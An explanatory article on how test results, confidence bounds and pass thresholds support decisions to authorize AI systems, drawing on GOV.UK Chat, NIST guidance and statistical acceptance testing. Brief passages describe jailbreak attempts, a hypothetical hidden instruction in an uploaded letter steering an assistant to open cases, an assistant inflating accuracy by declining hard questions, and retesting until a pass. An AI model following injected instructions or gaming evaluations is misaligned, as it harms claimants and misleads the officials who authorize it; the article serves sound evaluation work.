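# Test results and pass thresholds as evidence for authorizing AI systems

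## What an authorization decision asks of test results

Authorization is a recorded decision by a named authority to let a system operate under stated conditions for a stated time. Government agencies make these decisions before they deploy a new chatbot, and AI companies make comparable ones before they release a new model. Much of the evidence comes from tests, which measure how often the system is right and how well it resists misuse. Testers compare the results with thresholds and give them to someone who must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That person needs more than a test score, because the risk concerns what will happen to people once the system is in use.

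Suppose a benefits agency has built an assistant for its website. Someone who has just lost a job can ask whether part-time work would reduce a housing payment, and the assistant answers from the agency's published guidance. It can also open a case, which creates a record under that person's name in the agency's case system and sets various deadlines running. The testers have finished their report, and the agency's chief information officer now has to decide whether to switch the assistant on.

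The British government recently went through much of this with a real system, GOV.UK Chat, which its Government Digital Service (GDS) built to answer questions about tax, benefits and visas from the government's web pages. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports a trial in which nearly 70% of surveyed users found the responses useful, but the answers were less accurate than GDS wanted for GOV.UK, so the team kept working. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) put accuracy at 90%, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark, and announced wider access. GDS then quietly released the system to users of the government's app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May, when it published *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The imaginary assistant is harder to authorize because it also takes actions, while GOV.UK Chat only answers questions.

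### Who accepts the risk, and how much

US federal agencies call this decision an authorization to operate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for those agencies, describes it in the glossary entry *authorization to operate* as a management decision. A senior official permits the system to run and explicitly accepts the risk of running it.

That person is the authorizing official. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* does not allow the official to delegate the acceptance of risk, so a testing team can report that a system passed but cannot accept the risk on an agency's behalf. At the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs large US public health insurance programmes, the chief information officer is the authorizing official, and CMS makes no provision for a stand-in. An authorization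 there usually lasts three years, but a major change to the system requires a new one.

Conditions can be quite narrow. For an earlier pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the official transparency record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, set a ceiling of 2,000 users and a period of four weeks, after which access would end. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.)

The official accepts the residual risk, which usually means the portion of risk left once security measures are in place, as in NIST's *residual risk*. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for connecting tests to authorization decisions that has not yet been empirically validated, defines it more strictly, counting only safeguards that evidence shows to work. This stricter definition is more useful here. Suppose the benefits agency requires a caseworker to confirm every case the assistant opens. If caseworkers click through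 hundreds of confirmations a day without reading them, the safeguard is in place but the residual risk is about the same as before.

The official then compares the residual risk with the agency's risk tolerance, the amount it has said it will accept. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI risk framework, describes tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and leaves the amount to each organization. An agency that never states a tolerance can still run tests and get high scores, but it has nothing to compare them with.

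Even with a stated tolerance, comparing test scores against it takes some work because the two tend to be in different units. A test measures the share of answers that were wrong, while the agency cares about how many people lose money or miss a deadline. Srivastava connects the two by splitting expected loss into the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure gets past the safeguards and harms someone, and the severity of that harm. An accuracy test helps estimate the chance of failure but provides little information about the other two. Whether a wrong answer about a deadline harms a claimant depends partly on whether the claimant checks the official page, and GDS found in its first experiment that some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

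Harm can also occur when nothing has failed. The assistant might open every case correctly but open so many that caseworkers fall behind on the urgent ones. Counting wrong answers would not reveal this problem. The official accepts the residual risk, but as NIST points out, the people who use the service bear much of it. That is a good reason to write it down where they can see it.

### Why the decision concerns a system and not a model

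The chief information officer is deciding whether to authorize a configured system, which includes a model and its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting of use. According to DSIT, for example, the pilot version of GOV.UK Chat used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write answers from a search index of roughly 100,000 government pages, which the team had filtered from more than 700,000 to keep out personal data. A pattern check rejected any question that contained an email address or a card number. Another step sorted questions by what the user seemed to want, and a further model call checked each answer before the user saw it. A change to any of these parts can affect how often the system is right or how easily someone can misuse it.

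If the same model gets permission to write to a case system, its benchmark scores stay the same, but a mistake that used to produce a misleading paragraph can now produce a record in the wrong person's name. This is why US Department of Defense guidance (DoD, 2025) does not require a separate authorization to operate for an AI model and instead puts the evidence about the model into the file for the larger system.

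Testing the parts separately can miss the same kind of problem. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that passes two reviews. A safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable, and a security team checks for familiar software weaknesses, but neither checks whether a doctored sensor reading could make the robot move dangerously. Similarly, a letter uploaded to the benefits agency might contain a hidden instruction for the assistant to open a case. The people checking the assistant's answers wouldn't look for it, and the people securing the case database might not either.

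### Three kinds of test

An accuracy test measures how often the system is right. Testers give it cases with known answers and count how many it gets right. Their definition of a right answer can change the score considerably. GDS rates an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content, so an answer that covers half the question counts against the system. GDS also reports how often users get any answer at all, which is 88% for questions within the assistant's scope. An assistant could improve its accuracy score by declining hard questions, so the official needs to see both figures. For the benefits assistant, testers would also have to check whether it opened a case when it should have, for the right person, and took no action when it shouldn't have.

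An adversarial robustness test measures how often a system withstands known attacks. Testers define a set of attacks, run each one a stated number of times, and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. During GOV.UK Chat's two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the assistant, that is, to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response, and its safeguards stopped them all. That is encouraging, but the attempts came from pilot users, and nobody had fixed the set of attacks in advance. The count shows how the system fared against those users, and is a weaker guide to how it would fare against the best attacks that experts already know.

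A red-team exercise shows what failures a determined searcher can find. People or programs try whatever seems promising, follow up on partial successes, and report the failures they discover. Microsoft, whose red team has worked on more than 100 generative AI products, describes the practice as probing whole systems and not just individual models. The output is mostly a list of findings, with some account of who searched, how long they had and what they could access. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the searchers were looking for failures and didn't sample ordinary use. DSIT reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and a separate security check both tested GOV.UK Chat for jailbreaks. Both found it resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee every future attempt would fail.

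A good result on one of these tests can't replace a result on another. A very accurate assistant may ignore its instructions the first time someone asks it to, and an assistant that refuses every request would resist attacks but be useless.

### Result, assessment and decision

The agency now has many test results, but they do not by themselves determine whether it should authorize the system. Srivastava proposes three separate records: the test result, the assessment of what that result supports, and the deployment decision. Following a single number through these records shows that the separation is more than a formality.

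Suppose a particular version of the assistant, tested on a particular day, answered 460 of 500 housing questions correctly. Two people checking the count should agree on that test result. The assessment takes more judgement. A reviewer notices that all 500 questions came from the agency's list of frequently asked questions, so the result supports a claim about common questions phrased in the agency's own language. It gives little support for a claim about people in unusual circumstances, and none for a claim about opening cases. The chief information officer reads the test result and the assessment, then authorizes the assistant to answer housing questions for six months, with case opening switched off until someone tests it.

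Another official could read the same two documents, agree about the evidence, and still refuse authorization. The two officials might have different tolerances, or different views of what happens to claimants while the service stays closed.

The records also need to stay separate over time. When a team repairs a defect and assessors check the repair, NIST has the assessors add the new findings and leave the original results unchanged. Anyone who later asks why the agency authorized the system can then see what the official knew when making the decision.

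Public accounts tend not to separate the three. In its summary of the pilots, GDS reports that accuracy reached 90%, that the safeguards stopped every jailbreak, and that it felt confident enough to widen access. It links these results to the decision only briefly, saying that its accuracy is in line with industry benchmarks and that the assistant beats widely used consumer products on questions about government. These comparisons show how GOV.UK Chat ranks against its competitors, but not how many wrong answers about benefits the government was prepared to accept, though GDS may well have settled that figure internally.

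### Pass thresholds, trigger thresholds and decision cutoffs

A test score can pass or fail only against a required value, called the pass threshold. A score of 90% passes if the threshold is 85% and fails if it is 95%. The benefits agency might set a rule that the assistant stays off unless at least 95% of its test answers are correct.

A trigger threshold is a value at which further duties or safeguards apply. The agency might decide that after ten complaints in a week about wrongly opened cases, a caseworker must review every new case. CMS has a similar dashboard for systems already in operation, which raises an alert when a metric exceeds the agency's defined tolerance. Reaching a trigger threshold does not mean that a system has passed anything, and it does not necessarily mean that the system must shut down.

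The decision cutoff is the score at which a classifier inside the system changes its decision. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes one safeguard that blocks inappropriate questions before the model answers and another that checks the answers afterwards. Suppose the benefits assistant has a filter that gives each incoming question a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything at 0.8 or above. The 0.8 cutoff applies to individual questions, whereas a pass threshold applies to the test results of the whole system.

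People can confuse the two because changing the cutoff changes the test results. If the agency lowers the cutoff to 0.6, the filter will stop at least as many attacks, and probably more. It will probably also block more honest questions, perhaps from a claimant who mentions violence at home while asking for emergency housing. The attack success rate may fall enough to meet its pass threshold while the share of legitimate questions answered drops below its own, even though neither threshold has changed. The cutoff is part of the configured system, so the earlier results describe a system that the agency no longer runs.

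### When the threshold gives the wrong answer

A false pass occurs when an unacceptable system meets the threshold. For example, the benefits assistant scores 96 out of 100 on the agency's questions, goes live, and misleads claimants whose circumstances the questions didn't cover. A false fail occurs when an acceptable system misses the threshold, perhaps because the markers rejected sound answers that were worded differently from the model answer. People who could have had help at midnight then still have to wait for the phone line to open. False fails are easier to overlook because hardly anyone complains about a service that never launched, while claimants who lose money to a false pass may complain.

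"Acceptable" here means that the system's actual residual risk is within the agency's tolerance. Nobody observes that risk directly before launch, so nobody can tell from the test result alone whether an unacceptable system has passed or an acceptable one has failed. An official who reads the assessment may still catch such an error, and can refuse a system that met its threshold on badly chosen questions or order a new test for one that missed its threshold because of bad marking.

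## Statistical theory: setting a threshold and the errors it makes

Before a test begins, testers can calculate how often its pass rule would pass a bad system and how often it would fail a good one. To do this, they need to know the number of test cases and the number of failures the rule allows, and they must assume that the cases resemble what the system will encounter in use. Two rules with the same pass threshold can have very different error rates, so the threshold alone is a poor guide to how demanding a test is.

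### A score and its confidence bound

The benefits agency's assistant answered 460 of 500 housing questions correctly, which is 92%. If the agency had set a pass threshold of 90% and simply compared the score with it, the assistant would pass. But the 500 questions are only a sample of what claimants might ask, and another sample would have given a different score. An assistant that is right slightly less than 90% of the time would still answer 460 or more questions correctly in roughly 7% of such samples.

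A confidence bound accounts for this. The lower 95% bound is the true accuracy below which a score of 460 or better would occur less than 5% of the time. Here it is 89.7%, so the assistant passes if the agency compares the raw score with 90% and fails if it compares the bound. With two more correct answers, it would have passed either way. It would also have passed either way with 920 correct answers out of 1,000, which is still 92%, because chance affects the score less in a larger sample.

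Laboratories that check weights and voltmeters have the same problem. JCGM (2012), the international committee for measurement guides, calls comparing a raw measurement with a limit "simple acceptance". When the measurement is almost exactly on the limit, simple acceptance can be wrong up to half the time. A laboratory can reduce the risk of a false pass by moving the acceptance limit inwards, which leaves a margin called a guard band. If the guard band is twice the standard uncertainty and errors are normally distributed, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the true limit. Comparing a confidence bound with the threshold has much the same effect, and raises the benefits assistant's pass mark from 450 correct answers to 462.

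The drawback is that more good items fail. JCGM points out that, for a given measurement, reducing one error increases the other, and sometimes a false accusation is the error to avoid. Police using a radar gun with a standard uncertainty of 2% need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded a limit of 100 km/h. Similarly, an agency might reasonably require a test result to fall below the threshold by some margin before it shuts down a working service.

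A system whose confidence bound misses the threshold may still be good enough. Under Srivastava's rules, a claim about a failure rate counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, the claim is unresolved. The claim about the assistant with 460 correct answers would be unresolved, because the agency has decent evidence that the assistant is good enough, but not quite as much as it required. Testing the assistant on more questions might resolve the claim, provided that the agency had planned for them.

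### When no failure appears

For rare and serious failures, a test will often find nothing at all. Suppose the assistant opens a case in the wrong person's name with some unknown probability p each time it opens one. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a long clean run improbable. The upper bound at confidence c is the failure rate at which the chance of a clean run has dropped to exactly 1 − c:

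(1 − p)^n = 1 − c, which gives p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

If a system completes n trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Getting this bound below 10% takes 29 trials with no failures, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that no complications in n operations still leaves a maximum risk of about 3/n, once n is above 30. Surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. For the 508 jailbreak attempts that GOV.UK Chat stopped during its pilots, this approximation gives an upper bound of about 0.6%, or one success in 170 attempts. The bound holds only if the attempts were independent and typical of later ones, but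 some users may have tried several variations on one idea.

The confidence level is also part of the rule. *CORE-RL* (2026), which proposes a way to certify software agents trained by trial and error, needs about 45 runs without a failure to show at 90% confidence that an agent fails less than 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, it would need 59. A report that a system "met the 5% threshold" is incomplete without the confidence level.

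The bound is cautious by design, so it can mislead when used as an estimate. Suppose the benefits assistant opened 299 test cases correctly and will open 100,000 a year. Multiplying by the upper bound gives about 1,000 wrongly opened cases, and the agency might hire caseworkers to handle them. But the bound is close to the worst rate the test leaves plausible, and the likely number is much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% bounds can backfire in such calculations and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends starting from a prior, a stated belief about the failure rate before the test, and updating it with the result.

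Choosing the prior is difficult. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before testing, and after 299 clean trials it gives an average failure rate of about 0.33%. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.17%. Statisticians use both priors when they want to assume as little as possible, but the first implies about 330 wrongly opened cases a year and the second about 170. The team that built the assistant would probably choose a more optimistic prior than either. For a pass or fail decision, I would want a figure that doesn't depend on the builder's optimism, as would other readers, so the bound is better for that purpose. An estimate with a stated prior is better for planning staffing levels.

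### How often a good system passes

An operating characteristic curve plots the chance that a system passes against its true failure rate. It shows both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of failing a good one, which a threshold or a confidence bound doesn't. Factories have long used these curves to decide whether to accept a batch of goods from a sample, and *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025) traces them to the statistician Walter Shewhart and to later work by Dodge and Romig.

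Under the rule "no failures in 299 trials", a system that fails 1% of the time passes with probability 0.99^299, or about 5%, which is the false-pass rate the agency intended. A system that fails only 0.1% of the time, ten times better than the limit, passes with probability 0.999^299, or about 74%, so the rule rejects roughly one in four such systems.

Now suppose the agency allows one failure but runs 473 trials. The chance of passing is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

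(1 − p)^473 + 473 · p · (1 − p)^472.

The chance of passing is still about 5% at a true failure rate of 1%, but it rises to about 92% at 0.1%. Allowing five failures in 1,049 trials increases the chance of passing at 0.1% further.

| True failure rate | No failures in 299 | At most 1 in 473 | At most 5 in 1,049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 57% |
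| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A pass under any of these rules supports the same claim, that the failure rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. The longer tests mainly reduce the chance that a good system fails through bad luck. Allowing a failure does not make it easier for a system with a true failure rate of 1% to pass, and forbidding all failures gives testers a reason to keep the test short. An official may still find it hard to authorize an assistant that has already opened a case in the wrong name, and the team should find out why that happened.

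Even in a test of 1,049 trials, a system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the limit, has only a 57% chance of passing. *CORE-RL* states more generally that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the threshold.

For this reason, *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013) advises US military testers to choose two levels of performance, one that should pass and a lower one that should fail. Suppose a system that succeeds 90% of the time should pass, one that succeeds 80% of the time should fail, and the testers accept about a 10% chance of error at each level. They then need 86 trials and can pass a system with up to 12 failures.

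With a single level, the testers cannot make both error probabilities small. A system exactly at the threshold must either pass or fail, so a 5% chance of passing means a 95% chance of failing. Truett shows that a supplier's system can be likely to fail even with half the permitted failure rate. If the requirement is 90% success and the testers allow one failure in 50 trials, a system that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 28% chance of passing.

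When the budget fixes the number of trials, the choice of threshold determines who bears more of the risk. With 50 trials and the same two levels of 90% and 80%, allowing six failures gives a 10% chance of passing the bad system and a 23% chance of failing the good one. Allowing seven raises the first chance to 19% and lowers the second to 12%. Truett recommends showing commanders such options with the risks of each. Published standards don't always give the information needed to do this. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* notes that a German standard for concrete sets conformity requirements but gives no operating characteristic curves, so builders can't learn the error rates from it.

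### Setting the standard from the cost of each error

So far the 5% false-pass rate has been a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) instead derives the required strength of evidence from how serious each of the two errors would be.

Let L be the loss from a false pass divided by the loss from a false fail. Let O₀ be the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. Even odds mean O₀ = 1. After the test, the odds are O₁ = O₀ × the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable.

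Passing the system is the cheaper choice, on average, when

(chance it is unsafe) × (cost of a false pass) ≤ (chance it is acceptable) × (cost of a false fail).

Dividing both sides by the chance that the system is acceptable and by the cost of a false pass leaves O₁ ≤ 1/L. Substituting for O₁ shows that the likelihood ratio must be no greater than

τ = 1/(L · O₀).

A smaller τ requires stronger evidence. If the agency thinks a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false fail, and considers the system equally likely to be acceptable or unsafe before the test, τ is 0.01. The system then passes only if its test result is at least 100 times as probable from an acceptable system as from an unsafe one.

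To convert this into a number of trials, the agency has to define "acceptable". Kaur assumes that an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio for n clean trials is then [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n, where p is the unsafe failure rate. Reducing this ratio to 0.01 takes 915 clean trials if p is 1%, 9,204 if p is 0.1%, and 92,097 if p is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 items, so only the first figure is within reach of current practice. Kaur also derives an upper limit on what a clean red-team result can prove.

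The number of clean trials needed for a 1% failure rate rises from 299 to 915 because the question has changed. Requiring 299 clean trials ensures that an unsafe system passes at most about 5% of the time. But a system that fails 0.5% of the time, which is acceptable on Kaur's assumption, also passes that test only 22% of the time. If half of all systems are unsafe and the other half fail at 0.5%, about 18% of the systems that pass will be unsafe. An official deciding whether to authorize a system usually cares about this share, rather than how often unsafe systems pass.

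The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If an acceptable system fails a tenth as often as an unsafe one, 509 clean trials are enough at the 1% rate, because the two are easier to tell apart. If the agency starts out believing there is only a one in ten chance the system is unsafe, it needs 478 clean trials, even with the original definition of acceptable. A developer therefore gains from persuading the agency before testing that its system is probably acceptable. An agency that uses this method should base its prior odds on something the developer doesn't control, such as how often similar systems have proved unsafe.

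A deeper disagreement concerns L, because officials will differ over how to weigh one claimant's lost money against many people's longer wait. Srivastava's method does not price non-monetary harms in order to add them to financial ones, and it allows some harms to be prohibited outright, whereas Kaur's method needs the ratio. Still, an agency that picks a threshold without naming a ratio also trades one error against the other, and the formula at least lets other people see that trade-off and dispute it.

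### Other sources of a threshold

Many organizations base the threshold on the process that the system would replace. If caseworkers on the phone line answer 93% of housing questions correctly, the agency might require the assistant to do at least as well. This compares the assistant with what claimants would otherwise get, but it requires more test cases because the caseworkers' accuracy is itself an estimate from a sample. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 test cases for each of the two systems. Showing that one system fails less than 1% of the time can take as few as 299. Two services with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes. Caseworkers might make small slips across all kinds of questions, while the assistant might be wrong about every claimant who has recently left prison.

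A threshold can also be based on what the best comparable systems achieve. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and credit decisions, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but gives no number. The European Commission's *Recital 74* ties that level to the system's purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the requirement can rise as technology improves. But if every system on the market handles a certain group of users badly, a new system could match the best of them and still handle that group badly. The comparison also doesn't show how much harm is tolerable.

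Many of the remaining numbers are conventions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, reports that many teams in safety-critical fields require catastrophic failures in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios, and calls this a rule of thumb. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take 2,995 independent scenarios without a catastrophic failure. The survey also reports near-zero tolerance for violations of hard rules, which no finite number of trials can establish. There are conventions for error rates too. Truett would like to keep the chance of failing a good system between 5% and 10%, but finds that many military tests accept 20% because of cost. These numbers are useful defaults, but an agency that adopts one also accepts a trade-off that someone else chose.

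### A rule based on the provider's own claim

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a formula that combines some of these sources and turns the AI Act's "appropriate" level of robustness into a number:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ).

The baseline is the level of robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation. The provider also declares δ, the largest drop from that level it considers tolerable. The floor comes from the state of the art, for example a published benchmark, or an official European standard once there is one. With a claim that the system withstands 95% of attacks, a δ of 3 percentage points and a floor of 85%, the threshold is 92%.

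One objection is that a provider can lower its own threshold by claiming less, though not below the floor of 85%. A provider that claims 90% faces a threshold of 87%, and one that claims 88% or less faces only the floor. Declaring a larger δ also lowers the threshold. A provider whose system withstands 95% of attacks would therefore have good reason to claim only 88%, which would give it a wider margin above the threshold.

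The Act gives providers some reason not to understate their systems' performance. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and under the Commission's recital, they should declare performance metrics there more generally. A company that understates its system's performance may therefore lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but only if customers compare the figures and have a choice. The benefits agency built its assistant for its own use, so it has no customers to lose. For a provider like that, protection comes mostly from the floor.

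The baseline is more useful for catching deterioration. Paul and Nandy studied an advisory chatbot that draws its answers from a collection of documents. On a fixed set of 500 questions, its rate of made-up answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% as the company repeatedly rebuilt that collection. Suppose the company had applied the same formula to accuracy, with a claimed level of 96.8%, a δ of 3 points and a floor of 85%. The threshold would have been 93.8%, and the later score of 92.9% would have failed. With the floor alone, it would have passed.

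Another weakness of the formula is that it compares the raw pass rate with the threshold. With 200 attacks and a threshold of 92%, a system that really withstands only 90% of attacks would pass about one time in five. Comparing a confidence bound with the threshold instead would fix this without changing the rest of the formula. The values for δ and the floor are harder to fix because, as Paul and Nandy acknowledge, these values currently rest on expert judgement. Their method records each value with its source, so an assessor can at least challenge it.

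### Why the threshold has to come first

These error rates hold only if the agency chose the rule before it saw the results. If a team sees a score of 92% and then decides that 90% is enough, the operating characteristic curve for the 90% rule no longer applies, because the team might have settled on 85% if the score had been 88%. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires testing of high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", starting in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Kaur recommends that developers also publish their sampling plan and decision criteria in advance, so that outsiders can check whether they kept to them.

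Repeating the test until the system passes does similar damage. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing one test, its chance of passing at least one of five independent tests is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If the report leaves out the failed tests, readers can't tell that the chance of error was higher than 5%, even though nobody changed the threshold or falsified a result.

The FDA, the US medicines regulator, says in its guidance on out-of-specification results that its inspectors found firms that tested repeatedly until they got a pass and then ignored the failures. It calls this "testing into compliance". The FDA asks firms to set the maximum number of retests in advance and report every result, and it does not let them average a failing result with passing ones to get a pass. Suppose a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of its stated dose, and the first test finds 89%. Retests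 of 90% and 91% bring the average to 90%, which meets the specification, but they tend to confirm that the dose is low.

A team that reruns a failed safety test may accidentally get a better score from the same system, because many AI systems give different answers to the same question. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran harmful requests through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 20 times each with different random settings. A single run matched the majority of the 20 only 92.5% of the time on whether the model refused. Using three runs per request raised agreement to 95%, which is a good reason to plan for several runs from the start and count them all.

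An agency can allow more than one attempt and still limit the chance that an unsafe system passes. The simplest way is to make each attempt harder. If the agency permits five attempts and an unsafe system has a 1% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing at least one is just under 5%. Each attempt then needs 459 clean trials instead of 299.

Newer methods let testers look at the results as often as they like. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical practice, explains them through betting. Suppose a tester starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the assistant fails 1% of the time, believing that the true rate is 0.1%. Each clean trial multiplies the tester's money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure reduces it to a tenth. If the assistant does fail 1% of the time, the bets are fair and the tester has at most a one in 20 chance of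 ever reaching £20. The agency can therefore pass the assistant as soon as the tester reaches £20, and the false-pass rate will stay at or below 5% however often anyone checks the results.

A run with no failures reaches £20 after 332 trials, compared with 299 for the fixed test. A run with one failure takes 587, compared with 473. That seems a modest number of extra trials in exchange for being able to continue after a failure. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that a bet of this kind is equivalent to an older sequential test by the statistician Abraham Wald, without Wald's rule for stopping early on a poor result.

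The betting method assumes that the system stays the same throughout. A team that repairs the assistant after a failed test has a new configured system and can legitimately test it again. But teams often reuse the same questions, and after several rounds of repairs the assistant may have become good at those questions and little better at anything else. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in which AI agents modify themselves and keep the changes that score well on a benchmark. Its method uses the questions on which the old and new versions get different results to calculate a lower confidence bound on the improvement, instead of using the raw gain. An agency may find it easier to keep some questions that the development team never sees.

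### When the test items resemble one another

The formulas above apply to independent trials, but a list of 300 questions may contain far fewer, because test writers often start from a template and vary the details. If ten questions are versions of one about how savings affect housing payments, the assistant may get all ten right or all ten wrong, depending on whether it has learned the rule correctly. The later versions then add little evidence beyond the first.

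Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 when answers within a group are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. For groups of m questions, the usual correction divides the number of questions by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ.

With ten questions per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 questions provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. This smaller number is the effective sample size. With 25 questions per template and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, and the effective sample size is less than a third of the number of questions.

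The effective sample size is an approximation, and Kaur warns against putting it straight into the formula for an exact confidence bound. A beta-binomial model accounts for the correlation more directly by letting the failure rate vary from one template to another. Under that model, with 30 templates of ten questions and a correlation of 0.1, a system that fails 1% of the time gets a clean result about 12% of the time, compared with about 5% for 300 independent questions. Using the effective sample size instead gives about 20%, so by either method the test is weaker than it looks. Engineers who test concrete have a similar problem when successive samples come from the same mix, and *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* warns that ignoring the correlation can make acceptance probabilities too optimistic.

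The right correction also depends on what the agency wants to claim. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain because the benchmark contains only some of those questions. In tests of 22 language models, NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Running each question many times gives a more precise estimate of the assistant's accuracy on those 500 questions, but it cannot replace a broader set of questions.

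Published reports do not always include the data needed to make these corrections. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. In one of the four cases, about half the responses were affected. Users receive individual responses, and the published figures do not show how often one would be harmful.

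## Accuracy tests: measuring performance against a preset goal

Many AI systems answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows disease or whether a benefits claim looks fraudulent. They can miss a real case or raise a false alarm. A single accuracy figure combines these two kinds of error, so testers usually set a separate goal for each. Even when a system meets both goals, most of its alarms can still be false.

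### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a health service uses an AI system to screen 10,000 people for a disease that 2% of them have. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. If both are 90%, the results look like this:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
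| System raises no alarm | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. The system would meet goals of 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but only 180 of its 1,160 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. This share, called the positive predictive value, is low because people without the disease outnumber people with it 49 to 1, so even a 10% error rate among them produces 980 false alarms.

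The same system would do much better in a clinic where 24% of patients had the disease. It would raise 2,160 true alarms and 760 false ones, so 74% of its alarms would be correct. An official who knows only the sensitivity and specificity can't tell which of these situations to expect.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. It is 90% in the table above, but a system that never raised an alarm would be right 98% of the time and miss all 200 cases.

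Whether 980 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after an alarm. A second look at a photograph takes little time. If a benefits agency used a similar system to detect fraud and stopped payments while it investigated, 980 honest claimants might not be able to pay their rent.

### Moving the decision cutoff

Lowering the decision cutoff, the score at which the system raises an alarm, catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. The screening system might perform as follows at three different cutoffs:

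| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 80% | 10 | 1,960 |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 20 | 980 |
| High | 80% | 97% | 40 | 294 |

The low cutoff finds ten more people with the disease than the middle one, but also produces 980 more false alarms. If the health service requires at least 85% on both measures, the system passes only at the middle cutoff. The developer therefore has to set the cutoff before seeing the test results, just as the pass threshold must be set beforehand.

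Developers often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which summarizes performance across every possible cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A high AUC means a good cutoff probably exists, but the developer may not have chosen it.

### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system it had authorized in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It gives staff at a primary care clinic a recommendation on whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist.

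*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that provided the main evidence. The developer, IDx, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its goals and design. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took a four-hour course before operating the system.

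Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same patients' eyes, along with a scan that shows swelling in the retina. Three expert readers graded the photographs without seeing the system's output, and the majority decided the final grade. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and didn't let IDx see the results until the end.

Partway through the trial, researchers began seeking out people with high blood sugar so that they would have enough patients with retinopathy to measure sensitivity. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had retinopathy that was "more than mild", the level IDx-DR is supposed to catch. The system flagged 173 of them and cleared 556 of the other 621 people.

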